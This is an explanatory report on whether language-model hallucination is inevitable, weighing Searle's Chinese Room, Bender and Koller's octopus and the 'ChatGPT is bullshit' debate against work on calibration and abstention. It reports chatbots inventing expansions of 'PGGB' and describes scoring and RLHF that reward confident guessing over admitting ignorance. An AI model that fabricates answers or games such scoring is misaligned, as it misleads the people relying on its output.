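# Does a lack of understanding make language-model hallucination inevitable?

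## What the claim says and what "inevitable" could mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT, and they sometimes produce plausible, confidently stated falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT's answer gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude's answer named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are false. "Production Guild of Great Britain" would have been a true answer, and "I don't know" would also have been acceptable.

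Many critics attribute hallucinations to the nature of language models. They believe a model neither understands what it writes nor cares whether it is true, and some conclude that no engineering will ever remove the falsehoods. One can examine whether that conclusion follows without settling whether models understand.

### How a model comes to produce a falsehood

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

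p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of a word given the words before it. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. After "PGGB stands for", four words with the right initials make a probable continuation whether or not anything bears that name.

Developers set these probabilities in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its internal numerical settings to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). In his lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) traces the most basic cause of hallucination to this stage, because pretraining rewards plausible continuations, and when the model has no answer to draw on, the most probable continuation is still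 fluent and confident-looking. Bad data makes hallucination worse, but Kalai and colleagues argue that errors would arise even from a finite body of text with no mistakes in it, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn.

Post-training then shapes the pretrained model's behaviour. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or reward outputs whose correctness a program can check, as in mathematics and code. Another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from people's preferences. As Hanada sets it out, people compare two answers to the same prompt x and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r. Its training minimises

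−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where y is the answer people preferred, y′ is the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores correspond to a 50 per cent chance that people prefer y, and a lead of 2 points to about 88 per cent. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The score measures what people like. It measures truth only as far as the people comparing answers can tell true from false, and a wrong answer that looks convincing may do well.

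Calibration is the match between a model's stated or implied confidence and how often its answers are right, which is separate from how many facts it has absorbed. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Calibration alone does not prevent falsehoods, since a system that was always wrong and had zero confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated. But developers can use low confidence to trigger abstention, where the model declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Hanada describes one way to train a model to abstain, in which developers ask it the same simple question in several wordings and train it to output "I don't know" where its answers are not reliably correct.

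Common scoring methods, however, favour guessing over admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it has no information about. A guess of 10 September has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses ranks higher than one that admits it doesn't know. In a talk on the same research, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala argues that post-training destroys calibration when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

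In retrieval, a program fetches relevant documents from a database or the web when a question is asked and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can answer from them. None of the three chatbots appears to have searched the web for PGGB. Web search shows why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. An error rate measured on the model alone may not hold for the system.

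### The inference in steps

The pessimistic view predates the PGGB answers by some years. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will…*, quotes the linguist Emily Bender as saying "This isn't fixable." Bender argued that language models only ever make things up, so any correct text they produce is correct "by chance". Bender allowed that tuning might make them right more often, but said failures would remain, probably in obscure places where readers would find them harder to notice. Others make the point by calling the models' output bullshit, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true.

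Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) state the inference most openly in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. They argue that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, reproduces the relations among words but lacks what Martin Heidegger called temporality, mood and care. In their account, these structures anchor human understanding in a world. They conclude that hallucination is a defining limit of such models, one that added software "can mask but never resolve".

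Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. Language models lack understanding of what they write, or lack concern for whether it is true.
2. Whatever lacks understanding or concern for truth has an error floor, a rate of false statements that no improvement could bring it below.
3. So language models have an error floor.

Anyone who accepts the first two steps must accept the third. Philosophers have argued about step 1 for decades, and this report assumes it. The conclusion then depends on step 2, the linking premise, which often goes unstated and which this report tests.

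As worded, step 2 is too strong. Kalai and colleagues mention in passing an untrained model that completes every prompt with "I don't know". That model understands nothing, yet it never produces a falsehood. A defender of the premise could fairly reply that it was never meant to cover such a useless system. The premise then has to say that any system that lacks understanding or concern for truth, and still answers a useful share of the questions people ask it, has an error floor. This version is not trivially true or false. It also means that an error rate is of little use without the share of questions the system answered.

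Bender's phrase "by chance" presumably means that when a model is right, it is not because the model understands the facts. The phrase cannot mean that correct answers are as random as coin tosses, because models rarely hallucinate about the capitals of countries, as Kalai and colleagues observe. Bender may be right that understanding plays no part, but that doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong.

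### Four senses of "inevitable"

People who call hallucination inevitable may mean any of four things:

- Somewhere among all the inputs a model could receive, there is at least one that it answers falsely.
- The model answers falsely at some rate above zero on the questions people ordinarily ask.
- The rate has a floor that holds whatever developers build around the model, including retrieval, checking programs and training to abstain.
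- There is a floor, and it exists because understanding or concern for truth is missing.

Mathematical theorems support the claim that every model errs somewhere, and writers often cite them as if they showed something about ordinary use. But a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still rarely give a false answer in use. Suppose that half of all questions put to a model are one line long, a quarter are two lines, an eighth are three, and so on. Suppose also that the model answers every question of up to 20 lines correctly and every longer question falsely. Because questions can be any length, the model is wrong on infinitely many inputs, yet the chance that a question runs past 20 lines is 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. A service that received a million questions a day would give about one false answer daily. If the model answered correctly up to 30 lines, the chance of a false answer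 would fall below one in a billion, though the model would still be wrong on infinitely many inputs.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, with suitable algorithms and enough training data of sufficient quality, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, even when errors on infinitely many inputs are unavoidable. The theorem does not show that any existing model has come close to this, but it does mean that the existence of such inputs does not by itself explain a high error rate in practice.

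Claims about any model developers might build are harder to support. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that hallucinations are inevitable because some propositions will always be undecidable, whatever anyone does to a model's architecture or data. This conclusion does not follow, because a model can correctly report that a proposition is undecidable. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. OpenAI similarly says that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but that hallucinations are still avoidable because a model can abstain.

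Ackermann and Emanuilov object that a transformer cannot suspend judgment or decline to answer, because it can only add another token. That is true of the mechanism, but a model can still decline by generating the tokens for "I don't know". Their own example shows why the meaning of "mask" matters. If a prompt assumes that Aristotle learned from Galileo, a model may produce a fluent account of the influence, although Aristotle lived many centuries earlier. They concede that newer models are less likely to make this mistake, because reinforcement learning and retrieval often catch it, but they expect similar errors to appear elsewhere. If those errors keep the overall rate steady, the added software has only changed where errors occur. If the total falls, "mask" describes the model's remaining lack of understanding, but a user counting false statements would see a real improvement.

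The linking premise needs the last and strongest sense, in which the lack of understanding causes the hallucination. If something else kept the error rate above zero, step 3 would be true but step 2 would be unsupported. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which makes Claude, told O'Brien that models are designed to predict the next word and so will do it inaccurately at some rate. She did not mention understanding. OpenAI goes further with a comparison to pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to label photographs "cat" or "dog", but if the labels are the animals' birthdays it will always make errors, however advanced it is, because nothing in the picture reveals the date. A person who understood the task completely would guess no better, but could admit to not knowing. A critic could reasonably reply that people who care about truth hold back when they lack the facts, while a system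 without that concern has no reason to. The dispute is then about whether training can make a system hold back even if it doesn't care about truth.

### Reliability as something to measure

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. For PGGB, failure might be any false expansion of an abbreviation. The conditions might be questions from the general public with web search switched on, and the evidence might be a count of failures over a large sample, which would apply only until someone changed the model or the search tool. On their account, a system behaves reliably if it detects that its reasoning is unsupported and then abstains or passes the question to a person. They also treat a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning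 as a failure, which a simple count of falsehoods would miss.

Kalai and colleagues share this outlook and describe hallucination as an unintended result of training objectives and scoring, "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the problem being solvable, but their argument can be judged on its merits.

The record so far doesn't fully support either side. In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that hallucination would be in a "much, much better place" within about two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it. The PGGB answers came nearly two and a half years after he said this. Meanwhile, according to Kalai and colleagues, hallucination rates had fallen substantially since early models. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*,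 a release on the expert survey, also reports that hallucinations are becoming less common. Engineers would predict a falling rate, but the rate would also fall if it were approaching a minimum above zero.

Tests cannot establish that a system's error rate is exactly zero or that error rates cannot fall below some floor. If a system answers 3,000 ordinary questions without a falsehood, its true error rate could still be 1 in 1,000, because a system with that rate would do so about 5 per cent of the time. Error rates of 20, 10, 6 and 5 per cent in successive versions may seem to be approaching a floor, but the next version could still reach 1 per cent. A claim about every possible improvement needs an argument as well as data, and the argument has to cover the questions people ask and the systems people build.

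The strongest support for the linking premise would be errors that persist when the prompt contains the needed facts and the training rewards abstention, together with a reason to think that understanding would have prevented them. The premise would be weakened if developers made falsehoods negligibly rare, over a useful range of questions, in a system that understands nothing, or if a change in scoring or data alone greatly changed the error rate. A critic could answer that the improved system must have gained some understanding. If that means functional understanding, a capacity that shows in behaviour, then engineers have a way to lower error rates. In that case, the absence of genuine understanding, something further that behaviour need not reveal, has not imposed a minimum error rate.

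## Two thought experiments with opposite predictions: Searle's room and the octopus

John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus (2020) are both stories about someone who handles a language without understanding it. The philosophy paper *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls them similar in many respects. They are similar as arguments about meaning, but they make opposite predictions about error. Nobody outside Searle's room can tell that understanding is missing, whereas the octopus fails as soon as something new happens.

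### The room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to programs that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had built to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers will say he didn't eat it if asked, although the story never mentions this. Schank's programs could give the same kind of answer by using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

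Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first. A third batch comes with more rules, telling him which symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the second batch a story, the third batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers.

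Searle then supposes that he and the programmers become so good at this that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native Chinese speakers. He also answers questions in English, which he does understand, and people outside the room find both sets of answers equally good. Yet he understands no Chinese. He has everything the program could give a computer, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

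The best-known objection is that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all the rules and work outdoors, and would still know only that one squiggle follows another. Philosophers still argue about this exchange, but its outcome doesn't affect the error rate, because Searle stipulates that the room answers just as a native speaker would. If a native speaker would answer "I don't know" when someone asks what PGGB stands for, so would the room. If native speakers get 3 in 100 history questions wrong, the room does too. People who understand Chinese have the same minimum error rate as the room, so the missing understanding can't be the cause.

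Searle assumed that such a program could exist and did not show how to write one, so the room is not evidence that a machine without understanding can be reliable. But his argument supports at most step 1 of the pessimistic inference (that language models lack understanding), not step 2 (that anything without understanding has an error floor).

### The octopus

Bender and Koller presented the octopus thought experiment in "Climbing towards NLU" (natural language understanding) in 2020. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

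Small talk goes well because it depends little on what is on the islands. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it turned out. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it can't try the design. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often used to say after similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus must fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words to things in the world.

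In their view, a language model trained only on text is in the same position. It has the form of language, the words and their arrangement, but not what people use the words to communicate. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, a similar plea about a bear, and its replies would not have helped. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads the argument as predicting that more complicated queries would necessarily reveal how shallow the octopus's understanding is.

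The linking premise depends on this prediction, but the prediction is about failure in general, and hallucination is a particular kind of failure. The octopus's reply "Cool idea, great job!" contains no false statement about catapults. If it had answered the bear message with "I don't know", it would have been no use to A, but it would not have told her anything untrue. The story predicts hallucination only if we also assume that the octopus will keep sending plausible replies when it has nothing to base them on. Whether it does depends partly on what it gains from guessing. And since it is so good at patterns, it might well detect that a message is unlike any it has seen before.

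### How models handle new situations

The bear message has become a poor test because the web has so much advice about bears and discussion of the octopus. A model that now answers well may only be repeating its training text. A better test has a correct answer that familiar text would not suggest.

One early result supported Bender and Koller. In *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, a 2024 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Fernando Perez-Cruz and Hyun Song Shin tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on a logic puzzle called Cheryl's birthday. Cheryl tells one friend the month of her birthday and another the day, and the solver has to work out the date from what each friend then says about what he knows. GPT-4 solved the puzzle in its original wording, which is on Wikipedia, but did poorly when the researchers changed the names and dates. Those changes would have made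 little difference to someone who had followed the logic. However, Perez-Cruz and Shin add in an online annex that they did not explore how far better prompts could have improved the answers, so GPT-4 may have been able to do better.

A newer test had the opposite result. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to several models and asked for text that obeyed their rules. The title refers to a phrase from a 2021 paper that Bender co-wrote. The researchers define the strong form of the "stochastic parrot" claim as the view that a model's behaviour comes down to surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They therefore chose rules that conflict with common patterns and gave the models no examples to copy.

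Zimmerman and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen, one of which writes out its reasoning first, and collected 50 outputs for each combination of model and rule. For each rule, at least one model showed clear signs of following it, and for most rules most models did. Some translations into an invented language matched the answer key exactly. But the tasks were hard, the results varied widely between models, and familiar phrasing still strongly influenced the output. They conclude that surface patterns cannot explain the results, but that the results are not evidence of understanding equal to a person's.

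That counts against the firm version of the octopus prediction, which says that a system trained only on form must fail once the situation is new enough. GPT-4o is a weaker test of this than OLMo, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o on images and sound as well as text. GPT-4o also dates from 2024 and is far from the strongest model available in late 2026. And a model's ability to follow invented grammar doesn't show how often it makes false statements about the world. The results on both the puzzle and the invented languages fit a milder prediction, that models do worse the less a task resembles familiar text.

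### "This isn't fixable"

The best-known claim from this side that hallucination is inevitable comes from Bender, who told the Associated Press in 2023, "This isn't fixable", and added, "It's inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases" (O'Brien). Bender did not object to language models in spell checkers or automatic transcription, where a program has to judge which string of words is likely. The mismatch arises when people use the same technique to generate whole passages and then read them as answers.

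Bender has not softened this view. The slides for Bender's February lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026) repeat the octopus argument that a learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form. In June, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) proposed replacing "hallucination" with "undesirable output". It argues that the system produces all outputs in the same probabilistic way, so there is "no fundamental difference" on the system's side between desirable and undesirable ones, and only the people who interpret them can tell them apart.

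The strongest form of the argument is that no adjustment to next-word prediction can make its output reliably true, because nothing in the process aims at truth. The premise is a fair description, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Nothing in a mercury thermometer aims at the right temperature either, and the same expansion of the mercury produces both accurate and inaccurate readings. Manufacturers have still made thermometers more accurate by tightening the connection between the reading and the temperature. Training could do the same for the connection between a model's output and the facts. How far it can go is an empirical question, which the shared origin of true and false outputs doesn't settle.

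Bender's other prediction, that the remaining failures would be harder for readers to notice, has held up better. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported in May that AI tools might be hallucinating less, but that convincing false answers and plausible citations still slip past users. People who trust a tool also check it less. An error that nobody catches can do more harm than an obvious one, so the harm may not fall even if the error rate does. But the claim that the problem can't be fixed was about errors, so a falling error rate still counts against it.

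### Which kind of understanding is missing?

Together the two stories create a dilemma for anyone who infers errors from a lack of understanding.

If behaviour need not reveal understanding, as in the Chinese Room, two systems could give exactly the same answers, including the same false ones, even though only one understands. We therefore could not infer how often a system will be wrong from its lack of this kind of understanding.

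Suppose instead that understanding is functional, a capacity that shows in behaviour, such as giving A advice she can use against the bear. On this view, a lack of understanding predicts errors almost by definition. But the capacity comes in degrees, and a model that answers unfamiliar questions correctly more often than its predecessor has more of it. "The model lacks understanding" then describes the model's current ability, which can change, so it doesn't imply a permanent minimum rate of error.

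Searle accepted that his own understanding came in degrees, since he understood English, French less well, German less well still, and Chinese not at all. But he wrote that a computer's understanding is "zero", not partial or incomplete. He could hold this view however good the computer's answers were, because he did not base it on their quality.

It is harder to say which kind Bender and Koller mean. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that, by Bender and Koller's definition, a system that deals only with form does not understand meaning. If that definition settles the question, the octopus's answer about the bear is not evidence either way, however good or bad it is. Yet the bear is meant to reveal the octopus's lack of understanding. The same paper warns that, as a test of understanding, the octopus has severe drawbacks like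 those of Alan Turing's original test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

The dilemma is not conclusive, because error rates can fall without any gain in functional understanding, for example if developers store more answers or train a model to decline more questions. The only good evidence of a gain is better performance on unfamiliar questions when the model still answers as many of them. But the possibility of other causes hardly helps the pessimist, because the error rate still falls.

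A more serious reply is that good behaviour without genuine understanding is possible in principle but will never occur in practice. Perhaps nobody could write Searle's rulebook, and any machine anyone could actually build would need genuine understanding to answer as well as a native speaker. If so, a lack of understanding would predict errors in real machines. This position is coherent, but Searle's story can't support it, because the story assumes that the rulebook exists. The position needs evidence that systems without understanding stop improving at some point.

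### Could text alone impose a ceiling?

The training data is the best candidate for such a stopping point. Functional understanding may come in degrees, but a system that learns only from text might reach only a limited degree of it. Bender told TIME that nobody can expect a machine-learning system to learn "stuff that's not in its training data", and text leaves out a lot. People seldom write down what everyone can see, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. For example, they are more likely to mention that a banana is green or brown than that it is yellow.

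Colour is a simple way to test for the ceiling. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared models' estimates of the typical colours of everyday objects with people's judgments. The text-only models tended to follow how often colour words appeared beside an object's name, even when this differed from what people see. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) tested much larger models with the same kind of training, including GPT-3, and found that they came significantly closer to human judgments than small ones. At least part of the apparent limit was therefore due to model size rather than to learning from text. Colour is an easy case, though, because plenty of sentences mention yellow bananas. How a knot slips or a branch bends under load may be harder to learn from text.

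A system might learn more from text than the octopus story suggests, because the relations among words partly mirror the relations among things, much as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* reports that some philosophers answer Bender and Koller by appealing to such correspondences. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that a model may form abstractions because they make the next word easier to predict. Whether these correspondences amount to meaning is disputed, but a model can use them to reach correct answers either way.

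Showing that a ceiling exists would take a controlled comparison. Researchers could train two series of models of increasing size on the same text and give one series images, video or a robot's experience as well. They would then test both on physical situations absent from their training data. If the text-only models did worse at each size, they might just be learning more slowly. The results would point to a ceiling if the text-only models' error rate levelled off while the other series kept improving, and if neither more text nor a full written description of the situation closed the gap.

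Even that would only limit what the model can get right. It would also guarantee a minimum rate of errors only if the model kept answering falsely after training that rewarded it for saying "I don't know". Someone who has never seen a coconut can admit it. A system that doesn't understand rope might be unable to tell which questions about rope are beyond it, but this requires calibration, which is separate from knowledge of rope.

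A limit on what models can learn from text alone would also not apply to many of the systems people now use. Bender and Koller accepted that other kinds of data could supply some meaning. They argued that a model trained on Java code, without seeing what the programs output, could not learn what the code does, but that a learner able to interpret unit tests (short checks that state what a piece of code should return) would have a partial connection to meaning. Developers now reward models for code that passes such checks, and they train many models on pictures.

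In the lecture slides, Bender also advises sceptical users to ask whether the input contains enough information to produce an accurate output, which is a more useful question than whether the system understands. The question "What does PGGB stand for?" doesn't contain enough information, whoever is answering, but adding the right web page to the input would supply it.

### Calculators, and people who understand

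The linking premise can also be checked against ordinary machines. Searle wrote that his adding machine understands nothing, and few people would disagree. Yet a pocket calculator answers every sum within its range and almost never gets one wrong. When such machines fail, engineers can usually find the fault. Intel estimated that its Pentium processor, on sale in 1994, gave slightly wrong results for about 1 in 9 billion random divisions. The cause was five missing entries in a table on the chip, and Intel fixed the errors by correcting the table, without giving the processor any better understanding of division.

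If the premise covers everything that lacks understanding and still gives useful answers, the calculator refutes it. The natural reply is that arithmetic is a closed domain, where every permitted input has one correct answer and a known procedure finds it. Open conversation has no such procedure. Questions can be vague or rest on false assumptions, the facts change, and people can ask things nobody has asked before. Success with sums is therefore weak evidence of success with questions about medicine or history.

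The reply is correct, and it saves the premise by narrowing it to open domains. But it also changes the explanation. The calculator and the chatbot both lack understanding, so that can't explain why only the calculator is reliable. The calculator is reliable because it has a complete procedure and the necessary facts, which the chatbot lacks. Understanding might still matter in open domains as a substitute for the missing procedure, which is presumably what the pessimist has in mind. One could test that idea by looking at how people respond when they fully understand a question but lack the facts to answer it.

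Psychologists have created this situation on purpose. In "Telling more than we can know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop to judge which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

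Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in a 2005 paper in *Science*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at the time in only 13 per cent of the switched trials. Including suspicions they voiced later raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Many explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing details found only in the photograph they had rejected, such as earrings. The researchers call such explanations confabulation.

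These people understood the question and every word of their own answers, and they presumably didn't want to deceive anyone. But they didn't have access to the real cause of their choice, and they were asked for a reason anyway. They could have said "I'm not sure why", just as a chatbot that knows nothing about PGGB could say it isn't sure.

The studies undercut the idea that understanding is what makes a speaker hold back when the facts are missing. A speaker who understands everything can still give fluent, sincere and false answers if the facts are unavailable and the situation calls for an answer. The studies don't refute the linking premise, which concerns only systems that lack understanding. They also don't show that people and chatbots err equally often, since both experiments were designed to mislead.

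## The argument that ChatGPT produces bullshit

The Chinese Room and the octopus are about understanding, but the pessimistic inference can also start from the other half of step 1, the claim that language models have no concern for truth. The best-known defence of that claim is "ChatGPT is bullshit", which Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow published in June 2024. Times Higher Education reported that the paper had more than 400,000 reads.

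Hicks and colleagues object to the word "hallucination" because a model perceives nothing and so cannot misperceive, and because it produces true and false sentences by the same process. They prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, though that word also comes from talk about people. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, class "hallucination" and "confabulation" as "mental metaphors", terms borrowed from talk about human minds.

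### Liars and bullshitters

In "On Bullshit", an essay published in 1986 and reissued as a short book in 2005, Frankfurt argues that a liar has to pay attention to the truth. To lie about where she was last night, she needs a belief about where she was, and she has to try to keep her listener from sharing it. A bullshitter needs no such belief. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it a wonderful place. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and he doesn't mind whether the audience believes it, as long as they think he is sincere.

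The liar and the bullshitter also hide different things. The liar hides what she believes the facts are. The bullshitter may deceive nobody about the facts, and his statements can be true, since the town's people may really be what makes it wonderful. But Frankfurt says, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

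Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, describes a practical difference between lies and bullshit. Suppose a friend wants people to think he has insomnia, so he always understates how long he slept. If he says three hours, you can infer that he slept longer. But if he has no idea how long he slept and says "three" because it sounds low, his answer tells you nothing about how long he slept.

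Frankfurt also thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk about something they don't know enough about. So the demand for an answer contributes to bullshit, along with indifference to the truth. The shoppers whom Nisbett and Wilson asked about stockings were under the same kind of pressure, although they presumably meant what they said.

### The case for soft bullshit

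Hicks and colleagues notice that Frankfurt describes bullshit in two ways. Mostly he describes something missing, a concern with how things really are. In places he adds something present, the intention to deceive people about one's enterprise. Some of his examples fit only the description without the intention. Fania Pascal, a friend of Ludwig Wittgenstein, told him when she was ill that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She can hardly have been trying to deceive him about how much she knew of such dogs. Hicks and colleagues therefore define a general category and two kinds within it:

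- Bullshit in general is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
- Hard bullshit is bullshit from a speaker who intends to mislead the audience about his or her agenda.
- Soft bullshit is bullshit from a speaker who has no such intention.

They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because they think it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, its design is the best guide to those intentions, and its developers built it to continue a text in a likely way, so that the result passes for human writing. It would then be aiming to convince people, with no interest in accuracy.

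Hicks and colleagues consider the objection that rocks also lack intentions, yet nobody calls them bullshitters. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and appears to make statements independently of its users and designers. Its design also makes it good at convincing readers, which a pen or a dictionary is not.

That deals with rocks but not with the pocket calculator, which has no intentions and displays answers that can be true or false. If a lack of intentions would make ChatGPT a soft bullshitter, it should make the calculator one too, however reliable it is. The natural reply is that engineers designed the calculator to be accurate and ChatGPT to be convincing. But then the argument depends on the claim about design whether or not ChatGPT has intentions, even though the lack of intentions was supposed to be enough for soft bullshit. Design is also the only part of the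 argument that bears on errors, because we can't infer from a thing's lack of intentions how often it will be wrong.

### The case for hard bullshit

Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead. Hicks and colleagues are more tentative about whether ChatGPT has such an intention, but they suggest two ways in which it might.

The first argument starts from function. Many philosophers explain a heart's purpose by its history. Animals have hearts because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals survive. Training resembles artificial selection, so it might give ChatGPT a purpose in the same way, and perhaps something close to an intention. Hicks and colleagues think that purpose is to imitate human speech. A successful imitation leads readers to think that a being with beliefs and intentions wrote the text, which is deception about the enterprise.

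The other way uses what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People do this when they say a chess program wants to protect its queen. Hicks and colleagues argue that we predict ChatGPT's behaviour badly if we treat it as wanting to tell the truth, and better if we treat it as wanting to pass for a normal conversational partner.

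They hold that even if neither way works, someone is still being deceptive, such as a student who hands in an essay that ChatGPT wrote. They call the program a "bullshit machine".

Both ways of finding an intention in ChatGPT depend on facts that developers can change. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, answers Hicks and colleagues partly with theories of technical function. One is Larry Wright's 1973 account, on which a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why the thing is there. On that account, producing likely text is a model's function if developers keep its settings for that effect, and producing correct answers becomes part of the function if they keep the settings for that reason. Routledge also draws on Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who connect an artefact's function to how its designers mean people to use it. Companies now offer chatbots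 for looking things up, so on a theory of that kind, too, "imitating human speech" seems too narrow a description. The intentional stance could also give a different result for a later model. If that model regularly declined to answer when it lacked information, treating it as wanting to be accurate would give better predictions.

Other critics think the word is wrong because ChatGPT has no motive. In *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, Tigard (2025) argues that recent writers conclude too quickly that models are bullshitting, since models lack the aims that Frankfurt attributes to bullshitters. This is an objection to the charge of hard bullshit, but Hicks and colleagues introduced soft bullshit as a category that does not require such aims. Routledge (2025), in the Times Higher Education article *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, argues that the concept itself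 requires an ulterior motive, because an actor rehearsing a play is indifferent to the truth of the lines and nobody calls that bullshit.

The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because everyone involved knows that an actor's lines are fiction, while someone who asks ChatGPT for a date usually wants the real one. Each side can quote Frankfurt. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* cites a passage in which he says that bullshitters care mainly about manipulating their audience. Hicks and colleagues can cite his 2002 reply to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, where he calls a lack of concern with truth the defining feature of bullshit. The dispute is about how to use the word "bullshit", and its outcome would not change the number of errors ChatGPT makes.

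Hicks and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to these critics. Their *Correction* of July 2024 (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) fixed some of the paper's internal cross-references.

### From indifference to unreliability

"ChatGPT is bullshit" does not claim that a model's error rate must stay above some minimum. Hicks and colleagues accept that a bullshitter can be more accurate than chance, since true sentences are often likely ones and good bullshit usually contains some truth. In their view, when ChatGPT is right, it tracks the truth indirectly and incidentally. They conclude that people should be wary of relying on any of its output. That advice is compatible with a very wide range of error rates. A model that gets 51 per cent of yes-or-no questions right is more accurate than chance, and so is one that gets 99.99 per cent right.

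One reader, Landes, goes further and argues that a language model only predicts likely words, so when someone asks it for the capital of Canada, there is "nothing there to do the caring", and the model is bullshitting even if it answers correctly. Landes also holds that a lie, unlike bullshit, has by definition some connection to the truth. Landes ends by calling AI a "useful but ultimately untrustworthy helper" whose work people need to verify.

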